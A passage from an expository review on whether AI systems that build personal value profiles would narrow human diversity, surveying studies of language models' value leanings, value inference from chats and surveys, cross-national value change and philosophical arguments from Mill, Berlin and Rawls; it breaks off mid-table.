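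People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, which answered freely in English, and used GPT-4o to judge where the answers fell on the two scales. All 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The exact percentage depends on how the researchers wrote the options and on GPT-4o's judgements, because people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote their own. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

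Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, the same danger pessimists fear from shared hiring software. Here it arose without anyone building a value profile. Optimists can therefore argue that leaving personal values unmeasured doesn't keep a system neutral, and that researchers found this lean only by measuring values explicitly.

The lean is also hard to correct, because it limits the answers people can choose from. Developers usually learn what people want by drawing several answers from a model and asking which they prefer. Suppose some mourners want a chatbot to offer comfort from their faith and others want secular comfort. If every answer is secular, the religious mourners can only pick the one they dislike least, and the developers don't learn what they wanted. Of sets of four answers drawn in the usual way, only 15 per cent contained an answer expressing traditional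 values, and 30 per cent contained one expressing survival values.

The remedy is to ask one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional answers and 53 per cent for survival ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted a given value, and trained two Llama models on its choices. Models trained on choices from the new sets expressed the value better than the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time, no better than chance, for those trained on choices from the usual sets.

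Meta used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Half of these people made at least 67 comparisons, enough for researchers to study individuals as well as groups. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where people disagree.

### Writing a profile from a person's ratings

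*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* tests whether a short description can stand in for a person's record of choices. An encoder, a language model given suitable instructions, reads some of a person's ratings and describes in plain words the values that might explain them. A decoder, a second language model, reads only that description and predicts how the person rated other items. The decoder can therefore predict well only if the description captures something useful about the person.

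The researchers worked with six datasets, including political opinions, judgements of offensive language and preferences between chatbot answers. They measured how much the decoder's average error fell when it had a profile, and compared this with the fall when it had the ratings themselves:

share kept = (E₀ − E_profile) ÷ (E₀ − E_ratings)

Here E₀ is the error with no information about the person. If E₀ is 1.00, and the error falls to 0.80 with the ratings and 0.85 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 75 per cent, of the usable information. On the four largest datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent. That is a share of the usable information in the ratings, which themselves leave much unexplained, so it doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the predictions were right. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" were abstract values, rights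 and duties, so only three of these results concern real people.

The comparison with demographic groups matters most to the optimists. Five of the datasets recorded facts such as age, sex and religion, and in four of them a value profile contained more usable information than all those facts together. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers very well. A system that knew only Marta's age, sex and country would treat her like every other woman of her age in her country, but a profile could distinguish her from a neighbour who shares all three and does not care about tradition.

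The descriptions also affect predictions in ways a reader would expect. In one example, the decoder predicted how two people would view a decision not to get vaccinated. It gave a 92 per cent chance that the person whose profile stressed individual liberty would call the decision moral, and a 94 per cent chance that the person whose profile put the collective good first would call it immoral.

The paper's ethical argument depends on people being able to read their profiles. Marta did not choose her country of birth, but she can partly choose her values, so describing her by values that she endorses may be fairer than describing her by her group. The paper compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they fit together. Marta's ratings are her judgements, the software infers possible principles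 from them, and she can reject any that she doesn't accept, which would also help to correct wrong guesses. The researchers have not tested this with users, and they leave for future work the question of how well people feel their profiles represent them.

### Putting profiles to use

A profile protects unusual values only if a system can act on it. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built tools that extract a value profile from text, prompt a model to express a value at a set strength, and check the result by ranking it against reference texts. They tested ten models on 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's.

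Profiles helped the models predict the most common survey answers of 22 demographic groups. Average accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 53.2 per cent when it was given only the group's name to 57.8 per cent when it was given a profile of Schwartz values, while two other models gained only 2.1 and 0.7 points. But Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed their answers when asked to reject values such as benevolence, a resistance that may be desirable, and most models barely changed theirs when asked to either embrace or reject conformity. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the strongest one dominated the answer. Two people who share a top value but differ on the other eighteen might therefore get much the same answers, even if their profiles are accurate.

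*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension of the same name that reorders a person's feed on X, formerly Twitter, according to values they choose. The user gives any of 78 values a weight between −1 and 1. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each chosen value, and the extension multiplies each rating by the value's weight and adds the results. Posts with higher totals appear first. If a user sets wisdom to 0.5 and humour to −0.3, a post rated 2 for wisdom and 1 for humour totals 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

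In an experiment with 257 Americans, 44 could choose from all 78 values and the rest from a shorter list taken from a single theory or review. Of the 78 values, 61.5 per cent were chosen by fewer than half of the users who had the option, but even the least popular was chosen by almost a third. A short list can also make people look more alike than they are. People with a short list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it only 0.07, perhaps because they preferred more specific values such as tolerance or broad-mindedness. Some participants with short lists asked for "queerness" or "cultural values", which the full library also lacked. The participants used the extension for only about ten minutes, on posts that X had already selected to hold their attention, so the experiment cannot show how such a tool would affect anyone's values over time.

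### Whether a few standard profiles would narrow people

Critics can object that a system meant to serve individuals will sort them into a few types. One reason to do this is that a shared profile reveals less about each person. Partly for that reason, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* tests sets of two, four and eight shared profiles. For ratings of toxic language and for political opinions, two profiles kept 60 and 51 per cent of the usable information respectively, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. For judgements of hate speech and for the dataset of abstract values, shared profiles lost much more.

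These averages can hide what happens to a minority. If a set of profiles kept all the usable information about 98 out of 100 people and none about the other two, it would still score 98 per cent. Merging similar values carries the same risk. Kolluri and colleagues reduced 111 usable values to 78 by combining those that often appeared in the same posts, and they accept that some people would consider the merged values distinct.

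The optimist can answer that even shared profiles are less coarse than the usual demographic categories. Two value profiles predicted ratings of toxic language better than grouping people by country did, so replacing countries with profiles would be an improvement even with very few profiles. This supports using profiles instead of demographic categories, but it doesn't justify replacing individual profiles with shared ones. A designer who wants to protect minorities would have to focus on the worst-served users, much as a high α does in the jury formula, by reporting how well the system represents them and giving them their own profiles when no shared one fits.

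### Whether personalisation would fix people in their present values

A profile describes what Marta valued when she gave her answers. If a chatbot and a news feed then show her only what fits that profile, she may have fewer experiences that could change her mind. For example, a system that had recorded that Nguyen pursued difficult climbs early on might never have suggested the elegant ones he came to prefer.

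Alexandria has a mild form of this problem. After a user responds to five starting values, the extension recommends ten more that resemble the ones she favoured. She can open the full list at any time, but it is easier to choose values close to those she already has. The starting values probably influence her too, since the most widely used value in the library was one of those five.

Letting Marta edit her profile helps only partly, because she won't change it unless she suspects it is out of date. Seeing values listed may prompt that suspicion. One participant in the Alexandria interviews noticed "obedient" among the values, connected it with videos about traditional wives, and decided she wanted less of it. A designer could also combine kinds of pluralism, so that a chatbot answers from Marta's viewpoint but regularly shows her the other reasonable answers. Whether chatbots change their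 users' values is a separate question.

Personalisation could preserve a society's existing diversity while making new diversity less likely. If it fixed people in their present values, those values would differ as much as before. But people who might have changed would lose the chance to, and their changes could not give rise to new kinds of values.

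## The view that the worry is overstated or that some narrowing would be good

Some sceptics say that people's values are not becoming more alike, so there is no existing trend for value profiles to speed up. Others say that a society would be better off without some of the values its members now hold. These claims are independent. Survey data can help settle the first, but the second is a question of ethics.

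### Whether countries are growing more alike

Predictions that values will converge are old. Marx and Engels argued in the 1840s that trade was wearing away national differences (Talhelm, 2026, *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*). Many later theorists expected industry, wealth and Western media to make every country resemble the rich democracies.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this prediction with World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They used 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. Some ask which qualities children should learn, and others ask whether acts such as divorce can be justified. The researchers put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers in each country. They then calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which rises as countries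 move apart.

Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent for euthanasia and by 42 per cent for teaching children obedience. Talhelm reports a 28 per cent rise across all 40 questions. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between the country's first and latest surveys. In Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

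On the questions that diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards personal freedom, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between how near two countries are and how similar their values are rose from 0.16 to 0.35, where 0 means no link.

The survey covered different countries in different years, so the percentages partly compare different groups. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not significantly further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, so divergence seems to have slowed. The result also depends on the 40 questions, which measure attitudes to particular acts and institutions rather than Schwartz's nineteen values.

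Countries can move apart even when they all move in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values of independence and self-expression between 1960 and 2011. If the slower countries eventually catch up, today's divergence will have been temporary.

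Talhelm doubts that they will all catch up. He argues that modernisation gives people resources, which they use to express values they already had. His evidence comes from the World Values Survey and Chinese censuses. Growing rice required villagers to share water and labour, and provinces with a history of rice farming still have more three-generation households and fewer people living alone. The correlation between rice farming and a set of such indicators rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while income per person grew about a hundredfold. This means that farming history now predicts a province's way of life better, but not necessarily that the provinces have grown further apart. Talhelm also accepts that modernisation reduces some differences, such as those in language and birth rates, and that values converged within the European Union between 1992 and 2011.

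### Differences inside a country

Marta's employer will compare her with other applicants from her own country, so the fear about value profiles mostly concerns differences between people in the same society. Country averages are a poor measure of those differences. For example, two countries might each have two people, who score 0.1 and 0.5 on some value in the first country and 0.5 and 0.9 in the second. If both people in the first country later score 0.2 and both in the second score 0.8, the gap between the country averages grows from 0.4 to 0.6, but the differences within each country disappear and the effective number of types falls from 2.8 to 2.

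Jackson and Medvedev also looked at differences between people within each country and found no general trend. Disagreement seems to have grown in some countries and shrunk in others. Countries whose citizens agree more with each other also tend to have values further from those of the rest of the world. Sweden and Ghana are both examples, though they differ from the rest of the world in opposite directions.

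The pattern also depends on the topic. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used the same survey to measure how much people's answers varied within each country in each round. People in poorer countries differed more about economic policy, gender equality and immigration. People in richer countries differed more about issues including abortion and divorce, because most people in poorer countries shared a conservative view. The study compares richer and poorer countries and does not follow them over time. If poorer countries took the same path as richer ones, they would become more uniform on some questions and more divided on others.

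Rigoli also describes a theory in which a society is most divided halfway through a change from conservative to liberal views. Before and after the change, most people agree, and the pressure to conform keeps dissent down. According to this theory, the present disagreement in rich countries could fade as one side wins.

Political positions in the United States have moved apart. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to sort survey respondents into two groups, making the positions within each group as similar as possible. The distance between the groups grew between 2008 and 2020. This is evidence against convergence, but people can hold different political positions while sharing most of their personal values. The algorithm also always produces two groups, so it cannot show whether the number of distinct groups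 has changed.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *World Value Drift* calls the worldwide divergence in values mildly good news for diversity, but suggests that elites in most countries are closer to the Western trend and that other people eventually follow them. The post gives no figures on elites. If it is right, managers in different countries who choose target profiles for hiring could have more similar values than their applicants do.

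### How quickly adults' values change

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years from 2008, and measured nine of Schwartz's values seven times. The researchers compared the order in which each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Half the participants had a correlation above 0.70. Baby-boomers had the most stable rankings, at 0.64, and Millennials the least stable, at 0.48.

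The researchers also checked whether people who rated a value more highly than others did in 2008 still did so later. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation between the 2008 ratings and later ones was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 appeared within the first year. Few people can have changed much in that time, so this part of the shortfall probably reflects imprecise answers. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, the twelve-year correlation without this imprecision would be about 0.83 (0.44 ÷ 0.53).

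Young participants changed the most. In 2008, Millennials scored about 0.98 points higher on stimulation, the value placed on novelty, than people of the same sex and education born before the Second World War. By 2020 the estimated gap had shrunk to about a third of a point. If each new generation starts out valuing novelty as much as the Millennials did, this narrowing doesn't make the society as a whole less diverse, though it could look that way to someone who followed only these participants.

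Few studies follow the same adults for many years. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* finds that older people rate conservation values higher and openness lower, but comparing people of different ages cannot show whether they changed as they aged or always differed. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies of adults have this weakness. The long-term studies that exist do not show that values are fixed. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used long-running German surveys and found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before adulthood.

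A three-year hiring fashion is therefore unlikely to change adults' values much. Young people's values change more easily, and a society's values can also shift as one generation replaces another, even if no adult's values change. If values change slowly, a loss of diversity would also be harder to reverse. These studies describe how values changed before software could profile large numbers of people from their conversations. They show that four decades of growing trade, travel and shared media did not produce general convergence. That is a reason to doubt that value profiles will, but only by analogy.

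### Values that few people would miss

The usual measures of diversity, such as variance and the effective number of types, don't reflect which values people hold. They could fall in the same way whether all the racists in a town changed their minds or all its musicians lost interest in music. Most people would welcome the first change and regret the second, so a fall in diversity is not bad in itself.

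One reason to select against cruelty or bigotry is that they harm other people. Someone can love tradition without harming her neighbours, but a nurse who enjoys frightening patients harms everyone on the ward, and few people would object if a hospital refused to hire him. Bigotry can also reduce diversity. If a town's majority persecutes a religious minority, some of the minority will leave and others will hide what they believe. Selecting against bigotry could therefore leave the town with more kinds of people.

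Value profiles are a poor tool for screening out cruel or bigoted job applicants. Schwartz's list of values does not include cruelty, and a bully and a fair but ambitious police officer might both score high on power over people. A low centred score for tolerance, which is measured relative to a person's own average, may mean only that other values matter more to that person. An employer who rejected everyone who scored high on tradition and low on tolerance would exclude some bigots, along with many devout people who have never mistreated anyone. Evidence of how applicants have behaved would better distinguish between these groups.

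People also disagree about which values are bigoted. Countries have moved furthest apart on whether homosexuality can be justified. Many people on each side regard the other side's view as a moral failing, so employers in different countries who all tried to screen out bad values might screen out opposite ones. The doctors who once treated homosexuality as an illness would also have described its disappearance as an improvement. Their example is a reason for caution before giving one institution the power to remove a value, though it doesn't show that nobody can ever judge a value to be bad.

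### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Whether a narrowing is acceptable also depends on how it happens. In the post *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) claims that people's values can change. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same claim and adds that some changes are legitimate and others are not. It argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

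Legitimacy in this sense depends on the process, not the result, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. Ammann's series illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks and gradually learns to enjoy the music. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the change and could have stopped it at any time. The third watches videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting until jazz becomes an obsession. This case falls in between, because nobody forced the person, but the system served its owner's interests and may have made it harder to stop and reflect.

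Whether people can stop a change in their values cannot be the only test of whether it is manipulation. Becoming a parent changes many people's values, and nobody can reverse it halfway, but it is not manipulation. Children also do not choose most of what shapes their values, and the series leaves upbringing and education for later work.

The test distinguishes between changes in value profiles that would look the same on a measure of diversity. Marta may read that her tolerance score is low, talk to a neighbour of another faith and come to value tolerance more. If thousands of people did the same, their society would become less diverse through a legitimate process. If they changed because employers threatened to reject them, the loss of diversity could be the same, but the process would be illegitimate.

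The test does not cover narrowing by selection, in which traditionalists become rarer because they have fewer successors, even though none of them changes her mind. Nobody's values have changed illegitimately, so anyone who objects to the result has to explain why the diversity itself was worth keeping.

### Mill, Berlin and Rawls on diversity

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gives the best-known explanation of why a society needs varied ways of life in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that because people are fallible, nobody can work out the best way to live from first principles. He therefore wants "different experiments of living", so that people can try out ways of life and others can judge the results. He adds that people differ as plants do, and that conditions in which one person thrives may stunt another. A society that approved only one way of life would fail many of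 its members and would have no other way of life to compare it with.

In these arguments, diversity is a means to better lives and to discovering better ways to live. Mill also thinks it is valuable in itself to choose one's own plan of life and develop one's own character, which he calls individuality. Someone who merely copies those around her uses no faculty but imitation, even if the life she copies is good. Individuality usually produces diversity, but people could also think hard and freely choose similar lives. Mill would have less to regret in that case than if they had drifted into those lives.

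Mill worried about homogenisation, but he did not want to preserve every outlook. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he complains that the English of his day read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes and fears, and he blames education, trade, better transport and the power of public opinion. He ends the chapter by warning that people who no longer see diversity soon become unable to imagine it. In the next chapter, however, he calls cruelty, malice and envy moral vices, and says that people may rightly condemn these dispositions as well as the acts they lead to.

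In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argues that genuine goods conflict. More liberty may mean less equality, and a judge who shows mercy may have to depart from strict justice. Berlin denies that any single formula can rank such goods or that a perfect society could contain them all. An employer who ranks applicants by their distance from a target profile has therefore chosen among goods, not discovered which applicants have better values. Gardels applies a similar view to AI in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*. He argues that no one conception of the good life suits all peoples, so aligning AI with "universal values" should mean recognising how peoples differ.

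Berlin's argument comes closest to treating diversity as good in itself. If tradition and adventure are both real goods, a society where nobody cares about tradition any more has lost something, even if its members are happier. But Berlin also holds that nobody can have every good at once, so every society will lose some. He does not think something is good just because people value it. He distinguishes his view from relativism, and says that the ends people can recognisably pursue are many but not unlimited.

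In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life. Their evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences shape their judgement. Rawls sees such disagreement as the normal result of free institutions, and thinks that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society united behind one doctrine on these questions.

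Rawls expects people to hold diverse values where they are free, so on his account the disappearance of that diversity would be a reason to look for coercion. This argument does not depend on diversity being good, either in itself or as a means. He also accepts, following Berlin, that every society excludes some ways of life, and he thinks that a just society must restrain doctrines that reject basic freedoms.

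### Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Some defenders of diversity support the instrumental argument with a theorem. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page start from a finite set of possible solutions. Each solution has a value, and one is the best. A problem solver is a rule that starts at one solution and stops at one that is at least as good. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions where the solver stops. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution.

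Hong and Page make three further assumptions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the current solution is not the best, at least one kind of solver can improve it.
- One kind of solver has higher ability than all the others.

Under these assumptions, if the same kind of solver can be drawn from the pool more than once, then at some group size a randomly drawn group does better than an equally large group of the best solvers from a large enough sample.

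Suppose that Carla and Dev revise bus timetables worth between 1 and 4 points.

| Value at the start | Carla stops at | Dev stops at | Carla and Dev together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Carla is more able than Dev, but a second Carla would add nothing, because both would get stuck at 3. Dev can help at that point. In a large pool made up equally of Carlas and Devs, a team of the most able people consists only of Carlas and averages 3.75, whatever its size. A random pair averages slightly less, 3.69, because a quarter of such pairs are two Devs. A random team of three averages 3.84, and larger random teams approach 4.

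The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that this theorem is trivial. The most able team loses because it consists of copies of one solver, and a large random team wins because the assumptions guarantee that someone on it can always make the next improvement. In her view, the theorem doesn't support claims about real groups of people. A defender can answer that even an obvious result may be a useful reminder that able people with the same training can get stuck in the same place. Finding out whether a particular team does so would take experiments.

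The theorem has a more basic limitation as a defence of value diversity, which is that it assumes everyone in the group uses the same V. They agree about which solutions are better and differ only in how they search. Suppose instead that Carla wants fast buses and Dev wants a stop outside every church. Dev's improvement from 3 to 4 could then make things worse for Carla, and she would undo it. The theorem does not cover such a group. Page separates diversity of values from diversity of search methods in *The Difference* (2007), and warns that people with different basic goals may find it hard to make decisions together. People with different values may also notice different things, which could help them search, but that would be a side effect of their values, and the claim would need its own evidence.

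### What each side has to concede

The survey data do not show a general convergence of values, so pessimists cannot treat value profiles as the latest step in one. They also have to say which values they fear losing and how. A society ends up with fewer kinds of values whether it loses a persecuting creed or a harmless tradition, and Mill, Berlin and Rawls all accept that a good society will discourage or exclude some outlooks.

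Sceptics have to accept that differences between Sweden and Pakistan do not help Marta if every employer in her town wants the same profile. The slow change in adults' values does not show what will happen to the next generation. People who want some values to disappear must also say who would choose those values and how, since a tool that can screen out bigots can screen out any other group as easily. The danger is greater if most employers rely on the same software, a practice that some people defend.

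Optimists face the same question when they decide which viewpoints to include. A developer whose chatbot can answer from Marta's viewpoint, for example, has to decide whether it should also answer from a bigot's.

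## Whether the models record unusual values as well as common ones

A value model can make people look more alike than they are, even before anyone ranks or selects them. If Marta has unusual views on tradition but software gives her an average score, her profile looks like her neighbours'. A chatbot company or city council that reads thousands of such profiles will then underestimate how much people's values vary.

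Leaving out unusual values weakens the optimists' case most, because a chatbot cannot serve Marta's unusual values if they are missing from her profile. Pessimists can treat such omissions as an early form of narrowing, but the omissions also weaken a later step in their argument, since an employer who cannot see Marta's attachment to tradition cannot reject her for it. Software could also do harm by inventing values. If it assumes an older colleague is traditional because of his age, he could lose a job over a value he doesn't hold.

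### Inferring values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues tested how well software can infer the nineteen Schwartz values from ordinary conversation. They used their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), a set of exercises in which people judge an AI system's account of their values. They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 (mean age 23) through personal and professional networks.

For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and played a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. The average participant sent it 159 messages. Participants also answered the 57 questions of the PVQ-RR, and a language model answered them on their behalf, using only the chat. In a two-hour interview, participants compared charts of the two profiles without knowing which was which, then read the model's reasons for each of its answers.

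The software gave the same answer as the participant 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. A random guess on a six-point scale would come within one point a third to a half of the time, depending on the true answer. The overall rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58. The software tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. In the blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire. Of the five who preferred the software's chart, one had misread some of the questions, and another thought Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers.

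The results varied widely between values. The last column below shows quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large misses more than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Value | Answers within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
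| Security (societal) | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The software's scores for independent thought were usually close to participants' own, but they barely distinguished those who valued it more from those who valued it less. This can happen when most people rate a value highly, because a high score for everyone is then nearly right for most of them but badly wrong for the few who care little about it. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because participants' answers to its three items on independent thought were not very consistent with each other.

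Yun and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, since 20 people are too few to generalise from. They also suspect that too few of their young participants held traditional or security-minded values. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the software would describe someone like Marta.

### Silence and persuasive explanations

One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The software gave him a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. He accepted this explanation when he read it, saying he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Another participant rated caring for nature 6 and got a 2, although he had talked about meditation, which he associates with nature. The software sometimes rated unmentioned values correctly. For example, it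 gave a third participant a 5 for national security, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

The chats probably reveal some values less often than others. Of the 2,207 topics that the software extracted from the chats, 18.6 per cent concerned leisure and 16.3 per cent work, but only 6.3 per cent concerned culture. If Marta's attachment to tradition shows mainly at funerals and religious festivals, she could chat for a month without revealing it.

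The method that Ye and colleagues applied to blogs leaves a value unmeasured, rather than scoring it low, if none of the writer's statements bears on it. But it is hard to tell how accurate the resulting profiles are. The method's judgements on single statements agreed with the same writer's overall profile in 86.6 per cent of cases, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Its scores for the four higher-order groups of values correlated only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an older program that counts words. That program also makes mistakes, so the low correlations don't show which method is wrong. Comparing the profiles with the bloggers' own questionnaire answers would be a better test.

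Several VAPT participants changed their view of themselves after reading the software's explanations. Some had good reason to, including one who realised he had misunderstood some of the questions. But the participant who had rated national security 5 may have talked himself out of a value he held. Optimists rely on people to correct their own profiles, which works only if people notice errors and trust their own judgement over the software's. If software regularly underestimated how much people value tradition and gave good explanations, many users might come to describe themselves as less traditional than they are.

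People may also approve of descriptions that miss what is unusual about them. In another exercise, participants rated AI-written answers to personal questions on the same six-point scale as the PVQ-RR. The average rating was 4.83 for answers based on their chats and 4.62 for answers based on their nineteen questionnaire scores. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, partly because participants found them pleasant and general.

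After the study, 17 of the 20 participants said they were worried about companies using this technology to build value profiles. Their worry was about privacy and commercial exploitation, so it does not show that they shared the pessimists' fear of a loss of diversity.

### Mistaking one value for another

Software can also detect a value but mislabel it. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's original ten values. Across 20 runs with different models, 68.3 per cent of the answers were right. The models correctly labelled 81.8 per cent of the texts about benevolence, but only 60.5 per cent of those about tradition and 47.5 per cent of those about universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

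Many of the errors went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 13.7 per cent of the tradition texts as conformity, but only 2.3 per cent of the conformity texts as tradition. A woman who loves old customs may therefore look like one who merely follows rules. The models also labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Tradition was the right answer for 10 per cent of the texts but made up only 6.7 per cent of the models' answers, so a population described this way would look less traditional than it is.

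The best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, got 85.9 per cent right and made far fewer of these errors. However, two human readers chose the same value for a text only 62.4 per cent of the time, so some of the confusion arises because neighbouring values overlap.

Even when readers agree on which value a text expresses, people who hold that value may not find the text similar to their own thoughts. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sampled two older collections of texts that people or software had labelled with values. It asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then compared their ratings with their questionnaire scores. The original label matched the values of the people who agreed with the text for only 5 per cent of the items from one collection and 10 per cent from the other. Software trained on such labels may therefore learn what annotators imagine traditional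 people think.

### High accuracy can hide a minority

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested predictions about individuals on a much larger scale. Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave models up to 200 of a person's statements and asked which other statements that person would choose. On the simpler version of the task, which grouped the answers to each question into broad positions, the models were right 55 to 65 per cent of the time for 800 test participants.

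Random choice would have been right about 45 per cent of the time. A rule that predicts the world's most common answer to each question for everybody was right 65.0 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's own statements, was right 63.5 per cent of the time. The rule is wrong whenever a person's answer differs from the most common one, so average accuracy shows little about how well a model records rare values.

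The statements contained more information than GPT-4o used. A method that predicted a person's answer by taking the majority answer of the most similar survey respondents was right 73.7 per cent of the time. A small Llama model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

They also measured how much each model's accuracy varied between groups defined by income, age and other characteristics. Llama 3.1 70B and one version of GPT-4o both had an average accuracy of 63.7 per cent, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much between groups. This comparison can reveal unequal treatment of demographic groups, but it may miss people with rare values, who may be scattered across all of them. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

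### How cautious guesses make people look alike

Software that is unsure about a person can reduce its average error by guessing closer to the population's average. Suppose that tradition scores in a town have mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). The software has a clue from each person's chat, and the clue has a correlation of r with the true scores. The linear guess with the smallest average squared error is

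guess = μ + r × σ × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person's clue is above or below average. Because z has a variance of 1, the guesses have a variance of r²σ². With r = 0.58, r² is about 0.34, so the guesses show only about a third of the true variance.

The most unusual people's scores move furthest towards the mean. Marta's true score for tradition is +0.8. If the mean is −0.72, the median from the 49-group study, she is 1.52 points above it. On average, the guess for someone with her true score is only r² of that distance above the mean, or about 0.51 points, so her profile would show about −0.2.

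The loss is even greater at the extremes. If true scores follow a bell curve, about 228 people in a city of 10,000 are more than two standard deviations above the mean. The software would score only about three people that high, so an official reading the profiles could conclude that the city had almost no strongly traditional residents.

A developer could restore the true variance by stretching all the guesses away from the mean. But the average squared error would rise from 66 to 84 per cent of the true variance, and many of the people given high scores would not truly have them. Software that makes the most accurate guess about each person therefore understates how much people differ.

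This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of VAPT. The study's 0.58 covers all nineteen values together, so part of it may come from priorities that most participants shared, such as ranking caring above power. A language model is also not a linear predictor, and it can exaggerate. One VAPT participant rated power over people 2, but the software gave him a 5 because he enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot.

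### How stereotypes differ from cautious guesses

Stereotyping also makes members of the same group look more alike, but it exaggerates the difference between groups. The table shows the errors from stereotyping and from cautious guessing for three invented people in a town and three in a village. In this example, cautious guesses halve everyone's distance from the overall mean.

| Tradition scores | Town | Village | Gap between averages | Variance within groups | Total variance |
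|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2, −0.5, 1 | −1, 0.5, 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Cautious guesses | −1, −0.25, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
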